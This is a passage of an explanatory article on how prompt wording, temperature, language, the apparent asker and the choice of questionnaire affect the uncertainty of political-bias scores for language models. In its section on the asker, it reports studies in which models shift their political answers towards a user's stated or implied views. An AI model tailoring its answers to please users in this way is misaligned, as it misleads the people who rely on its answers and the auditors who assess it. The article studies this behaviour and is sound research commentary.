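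To remove the effect of position, the researchers asked every question in four arrangements, reversing the order of the labels, the order of the symbols, both or neither. A model that only follows positions or symbols has an average score of zero across the four. Averaging doesn't correct for a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads, because the model can choose "agree" in any position.

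*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) used three versions of each of 89 political statements: the original, a rewording, and one that expressed the opposite political view. A model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite leans neither way on that pair. Combining the three versions with ten openings, from no introduction to "I would be really happy if you would give me your opinion", gave 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, which produced 88,110 answers.

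The openings mattered most for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored as moderately left-wing with one opening and strongly right-wing with another ("Please respond to the provided statement"). The base models' results are less certain, however, because the researchers discarded many of their answers as irrelevant or too unclear to classify. Models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind people actually talk to, were steadier. Their scores stayed left of centre, although GPT-3.5's distance from the centre varied a good deal. All eleven models are now several generations old.

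Haller and colleagues tried to reduce the uncertainty from prompt wording instead of averaging over different wordings. They showed a model 60 questions with a Swiss member of parliament's answers, asked it to predict that person's answer to another question, and repeated this for 192 members. The predictions changed less under paraphrase than the model's answers to questions asked without these examples. But the predictions measure how far the model misjudges Swiss politicians, not how it answers a user who gives no examples.

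### Decoding temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature 1 the model picks each next word according to its own probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable word (greedy decoding). Auditors like temperature 0 because repeated runs give practically identical answers, so the score seems to have no run-to-run uncertainty.

Suppose a model is almost evenly divided on a statement, giving "agree" a probability of 51 percent under one prompt and 49 percent under another. The auditor grades "agree" as +1 and "disagree" as −1. At temperature 1, changing the prompt moves the expected grade only from +0.02 to −0.02, though individual answers vary widely from run to run. At temperature 0, repeated runs give the same answer, but changing the prompt moves the grade from +1 to −1. The model is just as undecided as before, but the variation now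 appears in the prompt term of the uncertainty budget instead of the run term, so an auditor who uses only one prompt cannot detect it.

When Debevc and colleagues varied the temperature between 0 and 2 for their four largest models, the total scatter stayed roughly constant, but lower temperatures reduced response entropy and increased sensitivity to the prompt. This shift was pronounced in the Qwen models and slight in the Gemma models, whose answers seem to be nearly deterministic at any temperature. The team recommends temperature 1. Ten identical runs at temperature 0 show only that the result is repeatable under one prompt, so counting them as ten observations understates the uncertainty.

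### Scores near zero

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre of the compass in every language and every assigned role, which could mean either moderation or random answers.

The researchers told the two apart by looking at single items. For each item, they checked whether the model's most probable answer was one of the two "strongly" options and whether it pointed in the expected direction. For a model with no assigned role, the expected direction was left-libertarian because earlier audits had usually found models there. Random answers would score 50 percent on each check.

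| Model and role | "Strongly" options (economic / social) | Expected direction (economic / social) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no role | 79% / 78% | 50% / 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B, no role | 61% / 57% | 71% / 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to be a centrist | 21% / 26% | 64% / 71% |

The 1B model gave forceful answers in no consistent direction. The large model in its centrist role was moderate, giving mild answers that still leaned mostly one way. Without a role, consistency on the economic axis rose with model size in both families, from 50 to 71 percent in Gemma and from 55 to 67 percent in Qwen.

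A developer who compared only the compass scores might conclude that larger models are more biased, when the smallest model had barely responded to the content of the statements. Using more prompts would not correct this mistake, because it would only show more precisely that the smallest model's average is zero. A small uncertainty is therefore no evidence that the model was answering the questions.

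### Ordering models and locating one

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political questionnaires to seven models under ten different prompt openings, then used an analysis of variance to separate the effects of model and opening. On the five scales they highlight, the choice of model explained between 90 and 98 percent of the variance in scores, and the opening explained less than 2 percent. They concluded that ideological scores are largely stable when the prompt changes.

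One reason for the difference is that the changes were very small. The ten openings were near-synonyms, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition". Everything else stayed fixed, including the list of permitted answers and the output format. The standard deviation across the openings was between 0.12 and 0.40 points on the economic axis of the Political Compass, depending on the model. This is smaller than the language shifts in Debevc and colleagues' experiment.

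A share of variance also depends on which models are compared. The seven economic scores ran from −6.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to +3.0 for Grok 4.1 Fast, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. A typical prompt effect was 0.25 points, so differences between models account for 99 percent of the variance. Grok was the only model to the right of centre, but leaving it out only lowers the share to about 97 percent. If the standard deviation between models had been 0.5 points, their share would have been 80 percent with the same prompt effect.

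The "less than 2 percent" includes only shifts that the models have in common. If an opening moves one model left and another equally far right, it adds nothing to the prompt's share. The effect goes into the remainder, along with run-to-run scatter, and the researchers could not separate the two because they ran each combination only once. On the Political Compass's economic axis, the remainder was 2.6 percent, about five times the prompt's share. On the authority axis of the SapplyValues questionnaire, which is not among the highlighted five scales, models explained only 73 percent and openings 1 percent, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

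The two results are compatible. Sakhawat and colleagues show that swapping synonyms in the prompt's opening has little effect on how very different models rank. Debevc and colleagues show that locating one model on the scale to within half a point is much harder. A company that wants to know whether its model is left of a competitor's needs only the ranking, while a regulator with a fixed limit on bias needs the model's position on the scale.

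In another part of Sakhawat and colleagues' study, 26 models took each test ten times under an identical prompt with no added opening. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average economic score was −5.3 in one part and −6.3 in the other, and Llama 4 Maverick's social score went from −4.1 to −3.4. Both differences are several times the standard deviation across the ten openings. Adding any opening at all may have shifted the scores, or the models behind those names may have changed between sessions. The paper's lists of models also do not match perfectly, so a labelling error is possible.

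### Language

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that changing the language of a test does not shift every model's score equally, so the effect does not cancel out when an auditor compares models. They gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass to five models, four times each at temperature 0.5.

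GPT-3.5's scores changed the most across languages. Its economic score was −5.7 in English, −3.5 in Spanish and −0.9 in French, and its social score went from −3.9 in English to +0.3 in French. The scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large moved in the opposite direction in French, while those of Qwen-2.5 hardly changed. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five ranked in a different order in Spanish or French than in English.

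That count somewhat overstates how much the models' order changed. All four reversals on the economic axis in Spanish come from one model, Mistral Large, which moved from the rightmost position to the leftmost. Other reversals involve models that were nearly tied, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which were 0.06 points apart on the English social axis. The larger shifts are still well beyond run-to-run variation. The shifts most robust to resampling the questionnaire's items were all more than twice their own standard deviation across the four runs.

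Official translations may differ in meaning, so an apparent language effect could be a translation effect. To check, the team made new machine translations of the English test in Spanish and French. Thirteen shifts between languages had held up under resampling with the official versions, and twelve of them held up again with the same sign. The team then reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. The results changed much more this time, as the economic shifts from English to Spanish show. Positive numbers mean that the Spanish score was further right.

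| Model | Official Spanish | New machine translation | Both languages reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

Three of the five models shift right in one column and left in another, although GPT-3.5's leftward shift is practically zero. Anyone who ran only the last version would have reported that Spanish makes nearly all models more left-wing.

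The English reference probably explains much of that last column. Rewording moved the English economic scores of four models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, which makes the Spanish scores look further left by comparison even if they haven't changed. An error in the English reference shifts every comparison made with it, as a faulty reference weight would. The effect is also larger than any that Sakhawat and colleagues saw when they changed the opening, which suggests that the wording of the statements matters more than the wording of the request. These findings need some caution because the reworded tests ran in separate sessions, and translating a statement into German and back can change its meaning.

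Other teams disagree about how much language matters. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and colleagues (2026), who put 239 statements from voting-advice websites to six models in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. The choice of questionnaire may explain part of the disagreement.

An English-only audit needs a budget entry for language if it makes a general claim about "the model", but not if it claims nothing about other languages. The auditor could borrow the 0.5 to 0.8 points that Debevc and colleagues observed. Using the midpoint, 0.65, as the standard uncertainty and doubling it gives an expanded uncertainty of ±1.3 points from language alone. That would have been ample for Qwen-2.5 but far too small for GPT-3.5, whose French economic score was 4.8 points from its English one. Running the test in a second language is therefore much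 better than borrowing a figure.

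## How much does a score depend on who the model thinks is asking?

A prompt can also contain hints about the person who wrote it. Survey researchers call a similar problem interviewer effects, where people give systematically different answers depending on who seems to be asking. In 1988, for example, Anderson, Silver and Abramson examined how an interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers to questions about race. Language models have a comparable weakness called sycophancy, a tendency to adapt answers to the user's apparent views.

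A survey normally uses many interviewers, so part of their influence averages out, and researchers can estimate its size by comparing interviewers. An audit with a single prompt has, in effect, only one interviewer, so researchers cannot estimate that interviewer's influence from the audit's data.

### Changing only the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using three instruments: the Political Compass Test, a 25-question political quiz from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. They knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the survey questions, so they could calculate which group a model's answers resembled more.

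They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, adding a sentence about the asker. One version began "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view", and another began the same request with "As a conservative Republican".

| Stated asker | Survey questions on which models were closer to Democrats | How often models thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
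|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The middle column gives the range across the six models. All six were closer to Democrats on most questions by default, and closer to Republicans on most when the asker was a conservative. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI changed the share by at most five percentage points, so an introduction alone does not explain the shift.

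The last column comes from a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions. Before asking a model for its own answer, the researchers asked it which option "the person asking this question wants to hear". With no stated asker, the models named the option most typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time and the option most typical of Republicans 11 percent of the time. When asked to describe the likely asker, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time.

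Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual audit prompt is not neutral, and that the scores it produces partly reflect the model adapting its answers to an imagined auditor. They do not claim that a neutral prompt would remove the left-wing lean, and they consider such a prompt hard to define. They also warn that a model's account of what an asker wants may not match the computation that produces its answers. Their results cover only US politics and six models as of April 2026.

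### Why the conservative cue had more effect

The study's main measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far a model's answers would have to shift along the ordered options to match the answers of a party's supporters. On this measure, which here runs from 0 to 1, the conservative cue moved the answers by 0.081, about eight times as far as the progressive cue, which moved them by 0.010.

Accommodation would explain the difference if the models already treat a user who hasn't stated their politics as a progressive, because learning that the user is progressive would then change little. But the models might also have a stable left-wing lean and adapt only when a user disagrees. Or their default answers may already be about as Democratic as the measure can register (a ceiling effect). All three explanations predict a small shift for progressives and a large one for conservatives, so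 we cannot tell them apart from the asymmetry alone.

Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models with the strongest left-wing lean by default also moved furthest to the right when given a conservative cue, with a correlation of 0.80. They see this as a sign of accommodation, since a firmly left-wing model should shift little. With only six models, however, the 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 0.98. The shift is also measured from the default score, so if every model gave conservatives the same answers, those that started further left would automatically have moved further.

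A ceiling effect probably accounts for much of the asymmetry. In the main experiment each model gave one answer per question, but Democrats disagree among themselves, so a model's distance from them usually cannot fall to zero. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats choose the first of four options, 30 percent the second and 10 percent the third. A model that chooses the first option is half a step away on average, out of a possible three steps, a distance of 0.17. No other choice would bring it closer, so a progressive cue cannot reduce the distance. If the cue pushes a model further left than most Democrats, the distance increases. On the 30 most partisan questions, GPT-5 was slightly further from Democrats with a progressive asker (0.186) than with none (0.172).

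The eightfold ratio is also unstable because its denominator, the progressive shift, is small. Measuring both shifts by the distance from Democrats gives a ratio of about 13. When the researchers averaged four runs per question, the mean progressive shift disappeared. Calculated from the shares in the table, the conservative shift is only about three times as large as the progressive one.

Another of their experiments suggests that most of the default lean does not depend on the models imagining that an academic is asking. They introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree or a student. Neither of the first two introductions moved the average distance from Democrats by more than 0.035, compared with 0.469 for the conservative cue on the same questions. Both should have removed much of the lean if the models leaned left mainly to please a researcher. GPT-5 moved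 more than the others, by 0.143 for the ordinary American. The models also placed the likely asker of a question with no identity cue at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), barely left of the midpoint.

### Other models and other cues

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect also occurs in prose. They had 13 models comment on 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both sides of a policy dispute. Some prompts included a profile of the user based on one of Pew's nine political types, a paragraph of the user's opinions, or both. Three graders scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

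A user profile alone moved all 13 models towards the user's presumed side. The largest shifts were 9.0 points to the right and 7.0 to the left, far from a ratio of eight to one. The effect therefore generalises to prose and to other models, but without the lopsidedness. The profiles may exaggerate the effect because they give much more detail than a label would. The most conservative one mentions restrictive views on abortion and strong support for Donald Trump, and the system prompt told the model that it was writing for this user.

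Models that reacted strongly to a profile tended to react weakly to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5, one of the models most affected by profiles, even moved away from the opinions that users stated. When a prompt contained both cues, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the two kinds of cue have the same effect, or estimate their combined effect by adding the separate shifts.

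Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues' *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports the reverse asymmetry: in six of the eight models with usable results, a liberal user moved the answers more than a conservative one did. GPT-6 Luna's answers shifted by 0.51 points on a five-point scale for the liberal user and 0.17 for the conservative one. Different baselines may explain part of the reversal, because these shifts are measured from the answers given to a user described as ideologically neutral, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured from those given to an unidentified user. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which varies the user's nationality in questions about international conflicts, also includes a neutral persona to separate the effect of nationality from the effect of having any persona.

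Users can reveal their politics without stating them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for closed models.

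In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran the most realistic test, using 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their views over several messages before asking a question. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (it should always be legal), GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 with no information about the user, 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. These shifts of 1.6 points up and 2.0 down are nearly symmetrical. Since 6.79 leaves room to move in both directions, this is what one would expect if a ceiling effect caused much of the asymmetry elsewhere.

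Most of the other models usually refused to take a position on abortion, and some refused more often with some users than with others. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives but in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. An audit that leaves out refusals, or scores them as neutral, would miss this difference.

### Correct, widen or report a profile

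The asker's effect on the score is systematic, and its size can differ greatly between progressive and conservative askers, so an uncertainty budget cannot treat it as random scatter. Using the midpoints of the ranges in the table above, a typical model is closer to Democrats on 74 percent of questions by default, 89 percent when the asker appears progressive, and 29 percent when the asker appears conservative. A symmetric interval wide enough to include the conservative result would be 74 ± 45, which extends to 119 percent, above the maximum of 100 percent.

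A score's definition includes who the asker is meant to be, and the auditor needs to know this to correct for the effect. The right correction also differs between models. For an ordinary American asker, the average correction adds 0.035 to a model's default distance from Democrats, but GPT-5 needs one about four times as large, and DeepSeek-R1 needs a small one in the opposite direction. Measuring the score again with the intended asker is therefore safer than applying the average.

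If the claim is about users in general, the auditor can instead report an asymmetric interval, such as 74 percent with +15 and −45. This interval shows that the effect is larger downward than upward, but it is only a range between two tested askers and has no stated coverage. To call it a 95 percent interval, the auditor would need to know how common each kind of asker is. If every value from 29 to 89 were equally likely, the best estimate would be the midpoint, 59 percent, rather than the default score of 74 percent.

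A profile gives separate scores for an unidentified asker and for askers from each side, and each score can have the usual uncertainty from items and runs. It requires several times as many answers, but it needs no assumption about who uses the model, and readers can pick out the score that matters to them. For differences as large as these, it is the best of the three treatments.

### Averaging over a population of users

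Some readers still need a single number. An auditor can calculate one from a profile by weighting each score by the share of users it represents:

S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃

The weights w add up to 1. On the 30 most partisan questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's distance from Democrats was 0.258 with no stated asker, 0.173 with a progressive asker and 0.675 with a conservative one. The mixes below are invented.

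| Unidentified | Progressive | Conservative | Average distance from Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.26 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.29 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.40 |

Even with equal numbers of progressives and conservatives, the average differs from the default score because the conservative shift is larger. For GPT-5.5 on abortion, where the two shifts are similar in size, the 60/20/20 mix gives 6.72, almost the same as the default of 6.79.

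Once the auditor has chosen a mix, uncertainty about it can be entered in the budget like any other. Suppose the share of conservatives is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, while progressives stay at 20 percent. The standard uncertainty of the conservative share is then 0.10/√3, or 0.058. Replacing unidentified users with conservatives changes Claude's average by 0.675 − 0.258 = 0.417 per unit of share, which is the sensitivity coefficient. The resulting uncertainty in the average is 0.058 × 0.417, or about 0.024. A developer could estimate the shares from its own traffic, but an outside auditor would usually have to guess.

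A model's average score can also stay nearly constant between versions while its treatment of particular users changes. When Timoneda put the abortion conversations to Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, their averages were 5.10 and 4.72, with refusals scored as 5. But among answers to strong liberals that took a position, Grok 3 averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often the user had pressed for an answer.

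## How much does the choice of instrument change the result?

Switching to another instrument changes the items, answer format and scoring rule, most of which stay the same when an auditor changes only the prompt or the apparent asker. Among questionnaires, the choice has rarely changed which side of the centre a model is on. David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests in 2023 and got a left-leaning result on 14, according to *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026). In Sakhawat and colleagues' audit of 26 models with three questionnaires, 96.3 percent of the placements were left-libertarian. The choice of instrument has much more effect on how far left a model scores and whether it scores further left than its competitors.

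### Two questionnaires

Faulborn and colleagues tested 11 models with statements from two questionnaires, the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, using the same prompts and scoring formula for both. The two sets of statements gave significantly different scores for four of the models, including GPT-3.5.

The team compared the order of the models using Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs that both questionnaires put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It was 0.71 for economic issues and 0.60 for cultural ones. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so the order was reversed for about 8 pairs on economic issues and 11 on cultural ones. Much of the agreement may come from the difference between the four base models, which scored near the centre, and the seven models trained to follow instructions. If both questionnaires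 separated these groups perfectly but ordered the models within each group at random, τ would still average 28/55, or 0.51.

Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the Political Compass exaggerates the bias of some models, especially GPT-3.5. This conclusion assumes that the World Values Survey is closer to the truth. They trust the survey because researchers have documented and tested its questions. By contrast, they note that little is known about how the Political Compass was developed and that some of its statements have no clear political content, such as one about astrology. This is a good reason to prefer the survey, although its designers tested it on people, not language models.

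The choice of statements can change a model's score even when its answers are consistent. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work "should not expect society's support", and with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing. Many people hold both views, and their score depends on which kind of statement the questionnaire contains more of.

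### A questionnaire and a ballot

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) replaced opinion questions with actual political decisions, using two instruments. The first was Smartvote, an online questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. Barmettler compared 66 models' answers to 67 policy questions with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The second was a set of 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summary of each proposal, asked them to vote yes or no, and compared their votes with the recommendations of the six main parties. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the time, which left eight models.

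For each model, Barmettler sorted the parties from left to right and correlated each party's position with how often the model agreed with it. A correlation of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right.

| Eight models, averaged | Smartvote | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between party position and agreement | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
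| Agreement with the Social Democrats minus agreement with the centre party Die Mitte | +4 points | −22 points |

The models agreed most with the left on the Smartvote questionnaire and most with the centre on the referenda. All eight shifted in the same direction, which gives p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with eight models. But the correlations make the reversal look more symmetrical than it was, because they depend only on the order of the parties, and the Social Democrats' lead over Die Mitte on Smartvote was small.

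Barmettler also reports that a model's position on Smartvote did not predict its position on the referenda (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). Eight models are too few to establish this, because the 95 percent interval, roughly −0.8 to +0.55, includes fairly strong correlations. The models also differed little on Smartvote, less than the politicians within four of the six parties, which makes it hard to tell whether Smartvote positions predict referendum positions.

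The answer scale changed along with the questions. Smartvote has four options, from "yes" to "no", and the referenda have two. Collapsing four options into two can in principle reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it only lowers agreement. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to two questions. Party A answers "rather no" to both, and party B answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Barmettler's Smartvote formula, which penalises large differences heavily, gives 75 percent agreement with A and 69 percent with B. With only yes and no, agreement is 0 percent with A and 50 percent with B. Such cases would have to be common to explain the whole shift, and Barmettler concedes that the effect of the scale cannot be fully separated from a real change in behaviour.

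Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but reject concrete proposals for change, which left-wing parties support more often. Two models, Grok and Mistral, fit this explanation. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six voted yes about half the time, and their agreement also moved to the centre. The distinction between principles and proposals is also unclear, since one Smartvote question is about a specific policy, a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

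Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the results, in which case the referenda partly tested recall. GPT-5.4 voted with the eventual majority in 47 of the 48 referenda, and most of the results were probably in its training data. Barmettler replies that knowing the results would not determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that repeated the results would agree most with whichever party wins most often, and in Switzerland that is usually a centre party. Models matched the majority about as often in referenda held after their release, which counts against this explanation, but for some models there were only eight such referenda.

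The study is good evidence that a model can score left-leaning on a questionnaire without voting that way, and weaker evidence that the models are centrist. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested 11 models and found a similar gap outside politics. The models' descriptions of themselves in one conversation matched how they acted in another only for some kinds of behaviour, and not for sycophancy.

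### Reliability and validity

Two instruments can rank models differently because at least one is noisy, or because they measure different things. An instrument is reliable if it would give about the same result with a new set of similar items. It is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. An instrument can be reliable without being valid, as a consistent bathroom scale would be if someone used it to measure height.

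Social scientists check validity partly by comparing instruments. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the two standard criteria. Instruments for the same concept should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and the correlations should distinguish that concept from others (discriminant validity).

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, compared the results of ten instruments on ten recent models. They measured gender bias about occupations, and later age and class bias, but not political bias, so their study is a precedent for political audits but not direct evidence about them.

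The ten instruments differ greatly in format. In Marked Personas, the model writes descriptions of people. In WinoBias, it decides which of two people, such as a nurse and an engineer, "she" or "he" refers to. In a hiring test, it chooses between two equally qualified candidates. The team rebuilt each instrument from its published design, with 12 to 40 items, and converted the results to a common scale on which a positive score means the model favoured men or matched the stereotype.

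Guey and colleagues report that eight instruments detected bias. The other two are well-known tests on which recent models nearly always give the neutral answer. However, the team measured detection by the average absolute score, which noise alone makes positive. A model that chose at random between a man and a woman in 25 items would have an average absolute score of 0.16, more than three of the eight instruments found. The signed averages are better evidence, and five of them are clearly different from zero:

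| Instrument | What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes people freely | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Answers survey questions about work | +0.19 |
| Hiring | Has to choose one candidate | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

The same models appear to favour men when they describe people but favour women when they have to choose between them. Similarly, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions of people leaned mildly the other way on class. An auditor who used only one of these instruments could get the direction of the bias wrong for the other kind of task.

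### Agreement on ranking

To test whether the instruments put the models in the same order, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W. Each of m instruments ranks n models, and the ranks of each model are added up. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

When three instruments rank three models identically, the models' rank totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If each model comes first once, second once and third once, all the totals are 6 and W is 0. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, where m is the number of instruments, so the average is 0.125 for eight instruments.

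Agreement among the eight instruments was no better than chance (W = 0.07, p = 0.83). The calculation covers nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between job candidates. Agreement was also at chance level for class bias (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). It was above chance for age bias (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but that result covers seven models and is no longer significant without the instruments that have the least informative scores.

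Unreliable instruments cannot be expected to agree, so the team also estimated split-half reliability. They divided each instrument's items into two halves, scored every model on each half and correlated the scores. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so a standard formula, 2r/(1 + r), uses the correlation r between the halves to estimate the reliability of the whole instrument. WinoBias reached 0.57 and the hiring test 0.56, but BiasLab reached only 0.11. Several instruments had negative values, which means they gave no usable signal.

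The team's other measure was an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in item scores that comes from differences between models rather than between items. It was at most 0.12. This figure is for single items, so a long test can be much more reliable, but the correlation also falls when the models are alike. *Poli-Bias* used another kind of intraclass correlation to measure agreement between graders. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.83 and was likewise lowest for models whose scores covered a narrow range.

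### Noise or different quantities?

The instruments may measure the same thing, and the ten models may have been too similar to rank. To test this, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. Larger differences between models should make each instrument more reliable, and if the instruments measure the same thing, their rankings should start to agree.

Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas and from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab, but agreement between the instruments did not rise. W was 0.13 across all 16 models for the six instruments that the team ran on both the weaker and the recent models, and 0.11 (p = 0.68) for the six weaker models alone. The weaker group scored as more biased than the recent group on only two of the six instruments. Guey and colleagues conclude that the instruments probably measure different things, but stress that this is an interpretation,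 not a proof.

The test had little power to detect agreement among the instruments. Even if two instruments measure exactly the same thing, noise limits their expected correlation to √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. This ceiling is 0.56 for WinoBias and the hiring test, but only 0.21 for Marked Personas and BiasLab. Across all pairs of the eight instruments, with negative reliabilities counted as zero, it averages about 0.10, which corresponds to a W of about 0.21. W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so eight instruments this noisy would probably have failed the test even if they all measured one thing. The experiment with weaker models has the same problem because it left out WinoBias and the hiring test, the two most reliable instruments.

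The result also depends on whether the scores are compared by absolute size or with their signs kept. Mistral Large scored +0.83 on WinoBias and 0.00 on hiring, while GPT-5.2 scored +0.11 and −0.62. By absolute size, Mistral is more biased than GPT-5.2 on WinoBias but less biased on hiring. With the signs kept, Mistral is further towards men than GPT-5.2 on both. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two instruments is −0.60 for absolute scores and +0.55 for signed scores.

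For all eight instruments, signed scores raise W to 0.21 (p = 0.09). Guey and colleagues attribute the increase to a tilt that some instruments share, but a tilt that moves every model equally does not change the models' order. The instruments may partly agree on which models are further towards men but differ in where they place zero. Nine models are too few to tell. This matters for political audits because many report signed scores, and "further left than its competitor" may be a more robust finding than "more biased".

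*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks, so its correlations are less fragile. Its bias benchmarks, too, cover social rather than political bias. Model rankings on different bias benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero. Scores for gender bias and race bias on the same benchmark were more alike than scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer and scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

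This is the best evidence that noise is not the whole explanation, since a difference in format is systematic. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations do not prove a benchmark is badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts. A strong correlation does not prove validity either. Model rankings on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, probably because a model that reasons badly gives the same wrong answers as a prejudiced one.

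### Does the choice of instrument belong in the budget?

Metrologists often have to combine results from several methods. The main condition is that the methods measure the same quantity, or "measurand", as in the title of Kessel, Kacker and Sommer (2011), *Combining Results From Multiple Evaluations of the Same Measurand*. If they do so with different errors, the spread between their results is an uncertainty and belongs in the budget.

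*An Approach to Combining Results From Multiple Methods* (Levenson, Banks and colleagues, 2000) gives an example from the US national measurement institute, in which two laboratories measured the mercury in a reference material and found 0.368 and 0.310 mg/kg. Their standard uncertainties were only 0.008 and 0.002, so at least one laboratory had an unrecognised systematic error. The mean is 0.339, and an interval based only on the scatter of the two results would be about ±0.37, wide enough to include negative amounts of mercury. Levenson and colleagues instead assume that the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between the two results. Half the difference is 0.029, and dividing it by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.017. Adding the laboratories' own uncertainties barely changes this, and the final result is 0.339 ± 0.036 mg/kg.

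Barmettler's two results are more informative reported separately than combined. The models' preference for the Social Democrats over Die Mitte was +4 points on one instrument and −22 on the other. The same arithmetic would give a mean of −9, a half-difference of 13, and an expanded uncertainty of 2 × 13/√3, or 15 points. But "−9 ± 15" would suggest that the models have a single, poorly known preference, when a model might really answer questionnaires like a Social Democrat and vote like a centrist. Levenson and colleagues list not combining the results as an option when nobody understands the systematic effects.

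An auditor who has run several instruments on the same models can use the pattern of results to choose a treatment.

| Pattern | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Scores differ by the same amount for every model | Treat the difference as an offset and compare models within one instrument |
| Reliable instruments rank the models alike, with some scatter | Enter the spread in the budget |
| Reliable instruments rank the models differently | Report separate scores |
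| The instruments are too unreliable to tell | Add items before combining anything |

The last pattern may be the most common. Guey and colleagues estimate that, to reach a reliability of 0.8 on models as similar as theirs, the hiring test would need 38 items instead of its current 12, while Marked Personas would need about 250 and BiasLab 1,000.

An auditor who has run only one instrument can't see how much the result depends on it. The safest course is to name the instrument in the claim, as in "left of centre on the Political Compass Test", so that it becomes part of the definition of what was measured. A claim about political bias in general needs either results from more than one instrument or an allowance for the choice of instrument, which nobody can yet estimate well.

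### Averaging four measures

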